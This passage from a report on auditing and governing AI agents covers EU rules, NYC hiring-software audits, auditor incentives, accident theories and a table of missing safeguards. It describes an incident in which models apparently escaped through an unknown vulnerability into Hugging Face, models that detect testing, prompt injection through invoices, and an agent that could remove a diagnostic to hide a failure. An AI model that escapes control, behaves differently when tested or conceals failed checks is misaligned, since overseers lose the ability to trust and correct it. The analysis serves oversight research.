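The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, combine several of these methods. An approval authority, or a technical service working for it, audits the manufacturer's system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life. The manufacturer must document its safety concept and argue that the design handles the hazards, much as in a safety case. The authority tests the vehicle in selected scenarios. Once vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report safety-relevant events.

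Each part makes up for a weakness in the others. A well-run manufacturer can still build a dangerous car, and the safety argument and the tests may reveal the danger. The argument rests on assumptions about traffic that only experience on real roads can confirm. Reports from the road may arrive after somebody has been hurt, so they can't replace the checks done beforehand. An office agent needs the same combination on a smaller scale. For the invoice agent, that means an audit of how the company manages it, an argument for the limits that prevent the worst losses, and regular reports of wrong payments to someone who can withdraw the approval.

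Conventional car approval also shows how a good procedure can fail. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested and fully cleaned the exhaust only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. European manufacturers could choose which national authority approved their cars, and they paid the technical services that tested them. In 2018 the EU responded by giving the Commission the power to test vehicles itself and order recalls.

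### Who answers for risk inside the company

An auditor who finds a fault needs someone to report it to, preferably someone who didn't cause it. For the most advanced AI models, the EU's voluntary code of practice addresses this by separating four responsibilities. The table is based on Commitment 8 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and the last column adapts it to the invoice company.

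| Responsibility | Who holds it in an AI company | Who could hold it at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ownership | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research | Head of accounts payable |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who doesn't run that work, such as a chief risk officer | A risk manager outside accounts payable |
| Oversight | A committee of the board | The board |
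| Assurance | The head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | An outside auditor whom the board hires |

The arrangement resembles the "three lines of defence" used in banking and aviation. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes this model for AI companies. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that researchers answer to the chief executive, while the risk team and the internal auditors each answer to the board or one of its committees. The head of research then can't stop an unwelcome audit report from reaching the board.

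The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how companies should read these rules. It concentrates on the four responsibilities, which the Commission considers most in need of clarification. It interprets the wording, context and purpose of the text, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the results to set priorities and provide a detailed checklist.

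The study also covers two measures that these roles need to be effective. Companies must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a healthy risk culture. The code's indicators of such a culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on.

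This makes the code easier to apply and audit. But the study interprets rules, so it can't show that companies with these four roles have fewer accidents. OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, but the people in charge didn't stop in response. An auditor should therefore trace a few past warnings to see whether each one reached someone who could stop the system.

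### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is one of the few laws to have produced a large set of public AI audits. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their tools fall under it.

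The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law requires employers to report the ratio but doesn't set a minimum. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

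Many of the other ratios were hard to trust because of missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds on the effect. If a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom advanced, and the group of *x* further applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). Suppose 50 applicants in the example above had not given their sex. The women's rate could then be from 27% to 60%, and their impact ratio from 0.53 to 1.2.

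In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to one group, 70% of the reported ratios could actually have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share would fall to 28%, which is still high for figures that employers publish as evidence of fairness.

Some audits had little connection with the tool in use. The law lets auditors use test data when there isn't enough real data, and in at least one audit the test scores came from a random number generator. Auditors could also pool data from many employers, so an employer could publish an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. One auditor awarded "passes" even where demographic data was missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, though some failed audits may not have been published.

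The city did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 possible violations. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI performs these bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in the researchers' collection.

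Better enforcement would get more employers to publish audits, but it wouldn't make the audits measure discrimination. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, an American startup that automates compliance work, of selling unsupported certificates. According to *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), the company invented evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and sent customers to firms that approved whatever they received. The certificates concerned information security, mainly SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001. Sacra mentions an allegation that 493 of the reports were nearly identical. Delve disputes the accusations.

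The allegations in this case are unproven, but they show how much a buyer takes on trust. The invoice company might ask an agent provider for its security certificate and file it without ever learning whether anyone tested the controls. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the legal risk.

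Software that collects access records every night can give an auditor better evidence than a screenshot taken once a year. But if the same software also writes the auditor's conclusions, nobody has examined that evidence independently. A buyer can ask the auditor which tests it ran, how it drew its samples and what problems it found. A report that lists no exceptions and doesn't describe the tests should be given very little weight.

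### Who pays, who chooses and what the auditor sees

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when they want the company they audit to rehire them, and a company that can choose its auditor has a reason to look for a lenient one. The best evidence that these incentives affect audit results comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013. They randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid them for accuracy.

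Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants then polluted less, so better audits reduced harm. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of an AI company's risk management. Still, the result is a strong reason to treat how auditors are paid and chosen as causes of bad audits.

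Honest, independent auditors can also fail because they lack access. The auditors in New York couldn't calculate correct ratios without knowing applicants' race and sex. An auditor of an AI agent who has only the provider's summary can judge the written protocol. The auditor also needs logs and interviews to find out whether people follow it, and permission to test the system to find out whether it works.

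Public authorities have stronger powers than a hired auditor. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. But Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) argues that access isn't enough, because the Office still judges companies partly by their own criteria for what "safe" means, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing. One result is that companies use such different methods and baselines to evaluate biological risks that regulators struggle to compare them, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

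### Proposals for independent auditors

Many experts want outside audits of advanced models before release. In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that such audits would reduce that risk. Nearly all thought them technically feasible. These are opinions about audits in which the auditors have appropriate access, so they can't be used to predict how a system like New York's would perform.

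In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's rules. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models, but companies cooperate voluntarily, so it isn't guaranteed access before release. The government is also trying to build a private market for audits. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers how to improve the quality of these audits, and Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that ministers set up a group to work on this with BCS, the professional body for computing. A code of ethics and better training would help with incompetent auditors, but less with competent ones who want to keep their clients.

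Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that companies test their own models, qualified outsiders check them, and governments test the most advanced models before release. Scrutiny would increase with risk, which answers the objection that compulsory audits would burden small firms with harmless products. Microsoft also wants governments to build on practices already emerging in industry. That would save time, but Martino Lena criticises companies' influence over the criteria, and this approach could leave much of that influence in place. She proposes a public classification of the choices behind a safety claim. Developers could still choose as they like, but outsiders could see and compare their choices.

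Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena. These teams would see problems that a yearly visit misses. They might also come to share their hosts' outlook, so the EU would have to rotate staff regularly. Staffing is also difficult. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, and warned that government has to compete for such people with the companies it regulates.

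Random assignment, as in Gujarat, most directly addresses the problem of companies choosing and paying their own auditors. A company might be assigned an auditor who doesn't understand its system, but a public body could deal with that by drawing only from auditors who have passed a test of finding planted faults. Companies also fear that auditors will leak their secrets or pass them to a competitor, which is reasonable if the auditor works for both. Inspecting sensitive material on the company's premises reduces that risk, though it makes audits slower and more expensive.

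The invoice company doesn't have to wait for any of this. Its board can choose the auditor, agree a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result, and sign for three years without renewal, so the auditor has no next contract to protect. The report should go to the board and the insurer before accounts payable can edit it. Ten days of an auditor's time at an assumed €1,000 a day would cost about 5% of what the agent's everyday errors cost in a year. A new auditor will need some of those days to learn how the agent works, and the company will pay for that again each time it changes auditors, every three years.

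## Technology research or organisational design

Suppose the invoice company's board has another €100,000 a year to make its agent safer. It could pay engineers to build a better defence against forged invoices, or it could hire more clerks and an internal auditor. Governments and foundations face the same choice with much larger sums. The choice depends partly on whether the funder sees the control of agents as technology research or as organisational design.

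| | Technology research | Organisational design |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the money and the jobs | Machine-learning and security researchers | Safety engineers, auditors, trainers and managers |
| What counts as a result | A method that others can reproduce, such as a filter that stops more forged invoices | A working practice that reduces losses, such as a better way of paying auditors |
| Who answers for a failure | The developer, or nobody if the problem was unsolved | Whoever had the power to apply a safeguard and didn't |

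Classifying a failure as a problem of either technology research or organisational design can give someone an excuse. A developer that calls prompt injection an unsolved scientific problem can argue that nobody could have prevented a loss it caused. If a board treats every accident as a failure of management, it can blame a clerk for missing an error that no clerk would have found.

### The case for technology research

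The argument has three premises: agents act faster than people can review their actions, procedures can't supply missing methods, and some methods companies need don't exist yet.

The intrusion at Hugging Face illustrates how hard it is for people to keep up with autonomous systems. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) puts it at roughly 17,600 actions over several days, which would take one person 147 hours to read at 30 seconds per action. Mitchell and colleagues point out that testing multi-step agents thoroughly beforehand costs more than most deployers can afford, so somebody has to check the agent while it runs.

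But speed is partly a choice. The invoice agent could pay bills instantly, but the company makes it wait until the next morning. An agent that defends a network against an attack can't wait that long, so the premise is stronger for some jobs than for others.

Procedures have a different limit, because the model may not follow them. For example, an agent may act on instructions hidden in an invoice even if the protocol forbids it. Manheim and Homewood draw on control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine within set bounds. A controller needs a known system and enough feedback from it. If the setting changes, or nobody has restricted what the system may do, engineers can't design controls that reliably limit its failures.

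An organisational procedure can sometimes remove the need for a technical method that does not yet exist. For example, splitting the invoice agent into one agent that reads invoices and another that pays them limits what hidden instructions can do, although the model is still vulnerable to them.

Some methods are clearly missing. Nobody has a dependable defence against prompt injection, and some models can tell when they are being tested. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, although nobody has verified that the overseeing systems are trustworthy. Manheim and Homewood conclude that in some settings no existing method of supervision is enough.

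Together, these premises justify research for jobs where a company can't design around the gap, such as that of a general assistant that has to read and act on strangers' emails. They don't show that a lack of research causes most of today's harm.

### The case for organisational design

This argument also has three premises: companies leave known methods unused, whether safeguards work depends on incentives and authority, and only people and organisations can be held liable.

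The Singapore Consensus supports the first of these. Its summary states that "many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods" and calls for stronger incentives and accountability. Its conclusion adds that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck. This admission is more credible because the report is a list of research priorities, and many of its contributors are researchers who would gain from more funding.

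The statement has limits as evidence about agents. A later chapter more cautiously describes "some" incidents as "likely" preventable. The report doesn't count these incidents, and many of those it describes involve fake sexual images or chatbots that encouraged vulnerable users' harmful beliefs.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, find the same pattern in older disasters. They argue that people knew about the hazards but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting, so these disasters were not freak accidents, as is commonly believed. For example, before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the shuttle's rubber seals could fail in the cold.

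The warning that mattered is easier to identify after a disaster than before it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) report in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the shuttle had more than 4,000 components, some with backups, whose failure could destroy it, and more than 3,000 waivers that let it fly with possible problems unresolved. Managers therefore had to pick out the important warning from thousands before the launch. Kroll and colleagues also start from disasters, so their cases can't show how often organisations handle known hazards well.

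The evidence on incentives is better. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the MAX version differed in important ways, which pilots didn't know about. Two fatal crashes followed. Cases like this can't rule out other causes, but an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat came close to isolating the effect of incentives. When it changed who chose and paid the auditors, false reports fell by 80%.

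The premise about liability is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion. An employee considering hiding a failed check knows it could end their career. A developer can retrain a model or switch it off, but the model has no career to lose. DeBardeleben calls this difference "accountability asymmetry" and gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen an accuracy setting or remove a diagnostic. The job would then finish, but the scientists would lose the evidence that something was wrong.

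DeBardeleben doesn't conclude that liability is enough. A lawsuit comes after the harm, so the organisation also needs controls that work beforehand. For example, the process that proposes an action shouldn't be the only one that approves and audits it. Liability gives the organisation a reason to pay for such controls, but engineers still have to build them.

### Are accidents inevitable?

Safety researchers had a similar argument long before AI agents existed. It began with the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant. A valve stuck open, and the operators couldn't work out what was happening inside the reactor.

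The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part spreads to others before anyone can respond. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. In 1966, a piece of metal added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

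Perrow's theory predicts unforeseen accidents wherever many fast AI agents share tools and data, and it implies that adding another agent to check them is unlikely to prevent these accidents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a similar danger, in which agents that are too closely connected and too alike amplify one another's errors. The invoice agent is fairly safe by this standard because its payments wait overnight. It would be less safe if it paid instantly and negotiated with suppliers' agents. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular deployment has to show which interactions would cause the accident.

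Another, more organisational explanation for the Three Mile Island accident is that staff improvised around small faults for years, until the workarounds became normal practice (*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, 2026). The same could happen at an invoice company if its clerks got used to dismissing a certain alarm.

Other researchers asked why some dangerous organisations have so few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids, which they called high-reliability organisations. They credited the good safety records to habits such as studying near misses and giving front-line experts the power to act. Perrow had argued that complex systems need local decisions while tightly coupled ones need central command. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that high-reliability organisations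 handle this dilemma by setting goals and safety culture centrally but leaving decisions to the people on the spot. On this theory, two companies could run the same AI agent and have very different accident rates.

The engineer Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, thinks both sides are wrong. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) compares Perrow's classification of industries with their safety records. He rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial flying is very safe and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. He put manufacturing in the safest group, although many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred coupling partly from how often accidents happened, which would make the theory circular.

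Leveson and colleagues argue that engineers choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Its safety therefore doesn't show that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe.

Dulac and colleagues add that the organisations in these studies had an unusually easy choice of goals. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. Most companies have a main purpose other than safety, and employees can serve that purpose very reliably while making an accident more likely. For example, a clerk who always pays bills on time may also pay forged ones.

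Leveson's theory, STAMP, attributes accidents to inadequate control over how the parts of a system interact. She told the engineering magazine CONTROL that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". For example, an invoice agent might pay twice because a confirmation got lost. The theory predicts that an agent's safety depends on its particular limits and feedback, and on the people who set the limits and read the feedback. If it is right, accidents are avoidable, but careful staff can't make up for a bad design.

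Leveson's account fits the evidence best, mainly because it explains why air traffic control is safe and some "simple" industries aren't. But it is harder to refute, because after any accident an analyst can find some control that was inadequate. Testing the theory therefore depends on people writing down the dangerous interactions beforehand, as STPA requires.

### Dietterich's argument

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system together have to work as a high-reliability organisation. He starts from five habits of such organisations that Karl Weick and colleagues identified. The last column pairs each habit with one of his proposals for AI.

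| Habit | What people do | What the AI system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study near misses, and treat a lack of failures as a reason to look harder | Watch itself, the team and the surroundings for anomalies |
| Reluctance to simplify | Bring in people with different expertise to interpret an event | Combine diverse models, so that one model's error matters less |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group that always understands the current situation | Behave in ways that the team can understand and predict |
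| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising when something unexpected happens | Plan with people as events unfold |
| Loose structure | Let anyone raise an alarm and stop work | Send each problem to the person best able to solve it |

Dietterich also concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it can't be reliable. At 15 public events, face recognition helped the South Wales Police catch 234 wanted people but raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. Officers at an event could check each alarm carefully, but an officer with the same software in a body camera couldn't do so while facing someone who may be armed. More accurate software might change that, but until it exists, whether the tool is safe to use depends on the setting.

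His proposal that AI systems should monitor the organisation for problems such as complacency and hubris, and halt operations when they find them, is less convincing. Software can detect that a clerk approved 50 payments in five minutes, but it is hard to see how it would measure hubris.

The criticism by Dulac and colleagues also applies to Dietterich's argument. The habits come from organisations that understood their equipment almost completely, and nobody understands a language model that well. His advice on where not to deploy AI holds up better because it doesn't depend on those habits working.

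### Designing both together

Some researchers want to design the technology and the organisation together. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes building the principles of high-reliability organisations into agents. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to provide software that keeps overseers aware of what the agent is doing, and ask deployers to train and rotate those overseers.

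This is a substantive claim only if it means that the best choice of technology depends on the organisation, and vice versa, because nobody denies that both matter. We can test for this dependence with the example of the invoice company.

Suppose the company adds a filter that picks out suspicious small invoices for a clerk to review. A selective filter flags 40 invoices a day, which contain 60% of the errors, while a sensitive one flags 200, which contain 90%. Clerks tire along the curve Turan assumed, with a capacity of 50 reviews a day each. The table shows the share of all errors they would catch.

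| | One clerk | Four clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Selective filter | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitive filter | 43% | 90% |

A company that starts with the selective filter and one clerk would get worse results if it improved only the filter, because the clerk couldn't keep up. It would gain nothing if it only hired more clerks, because they would have nothing more to find. Making both changes raises the catch rate by 30 percentage points, but an engineering team and a personnel department that each tested only their own change would both recommend against it.

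At three minutes each, the extra reviews cost €320 a day and prevent another €515 in wrong payments, so they are worth it only if less than about 38% of the €515 would have been recovered anyway.

These figures rest on an assumed curve, so they illustrate the claim but don't prove it. The company could test all four combinations with 100 planted errors in each, enough to detect differences of this size. If the two separate gains added up to the combined gain, it would be enough to say that "both matter", and each team could work alone.

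Designing the technology and the organisation together probably matters most where a safeguard relies on someone's judgement. The bank connection's block on payments to unknown accounts doesn't rely on judgement, so it works equally well with one clerk or four.

### What is missing for each principle

The question becomes easier to answer for one safeguard at a time. For each of the ten principles from the Singapore Consensus's companion report, one of three things may be missing:

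- A method, if a willing and well-funded organisation still couldn't do what the principle requires. The remedy is research.
- Adoption, if a method works and would benefit the organisation, but the organisation hasn't put it in place. The remedies include better default settings, standards and training.
- An incentive, if whoever could apply the method would lose by it. The remedies include contracts, liability and independent audits.

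The placements below are judgements, and the last column gives a result that would overturn each one.

| Principle | Mainly missing | Evidence | What would change the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Adoption | Access limits are old technology, but PocketOS's token for web domains could also delete storage | Agents often get past correctly set limits: method |
| Traceable identity | Adoption | Cloud platforms offer identities for agents, but people still share their own logins | Companies that use these tools still can't trace short-lived agents: method |
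| Auditability | Incentive | Tamper-evident logs exist, but a provider that hands them over may help a customer to sue it | Providers share logs freely once a common format exists: adoption |
| Validated deployment | Method | Some models recognise tests, and results for one version may not hold for the next | Test results accurately predict errors in live use: adoption |
| Adversarial resilience | Method | Nobody has a dependable defence against prompt injection | A defence holds against attackers who know how it works: adoption |
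| Multi-agent stability | Method | Agents that are safe alone can fail together, and ways to test for this are new | Simple limits on speed and messages prevent most cascades: adoption |
| Runtime assurance | Adoption | OpenAI had a suitable monitor but hadn't switched it on before the Hugging Face break-in | Monitors in use miss most harmful actions: method |
| Interruptibility | Adoption | Stop controls are well understood, but four of 30 products had no documented one | Agents defeat stop controls that sit outside them: method |
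| Legibility | Method | A model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer | A technique reliably shows which information changed the answer: adoption |
| Human oversight | Incentive | Mitchell and colleagues find that developers mostly measure speed, accuracy and throughput | Rested, trained and well-rewarded overseers still miss most errors: method |

Four principles mainly lack a method, four lack adoption and two lack an incentive. This gives some support to the organisational side, but the count is weak evidence because the companion report drew its principles partly from what companies already do, which favours principles for which methods exist. The report also left out agents that work as built but pursue the wrong goal, a problem that would belong under "method".

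Human oversight is the least certain placement here. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even though they knew they were being evaluated. If better rewards and shorter sessions didn't help much, human oversight would belong under "method" instead.

Adoption also depends partly on engineering, not only on organisational design. A cloud host could make narrow tokens the default, and thousands of customers would then use them without changing how they manage anything.

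Research matters more for companies that want to give agents wider jobs. The invoice agent can do without most of the missing methods because the company has made its job so narrow, but a general assistant with access to email, files and a bank account needs nearly all of them.

### What was missing in three incidents

PocketOS mainly failed to adopt existing safeguards. A token with narrower permissions or a backup in a separate account would have prevented most of the damage, and both methods are old. The company also had a strong incentive to protect its own data. If investigators repeated the incident with a narrower token and the agent found another way to delete the data, the case would belong under "method" instead.

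Knight Capital belongs in the same group. A rule already required brokers to have limits that block bad orders, and the firm stood to lose its own money. Its loss was so large that the threat of a bigger fine would probably not have made it more careful. Evidence that managers rewarded technicians for speed and penalised them for delays would, however, point to incentives inside the firm as a cause.

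The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. According to DeBardeleben, OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, so no existing patch could have stopped them. He also notes that OpenAI had told the models to pursue advanced attacks and had reduced their tendency to refuse. But OpenAI later found that its monitor would have raised the alarm in time, so the main gap was adoption.

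OpenAI itself reported that finding after the event. If outsiders reran the attack many times and the monitor usually missed it, the main thing missing would be a reliable method of detecting such attacks. If internal records showed that managers understood the earlier warnings and restarted the tests to meet a deadline, the main thing missing would be an incentive to act on warnings, especially as another company bore much of the harm.

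All three incidents look like failures of adoption, but they are a poor sample. They are well known partly because investigators or the companies could explain what went wrong, and in hindsight people can nearly always find a safeguard that would have helped. In a fairer test, researchers would first list affordable safeguards, then draw incidents at random and have independent reviewers judge which ones those safeguards would have stopped. Fifty incidents would give only a rough estimate of the share that known safeguards could stop. Repeating the test every year would show whether that share falls as agents become more capable. A decline would strengthen the case for research.
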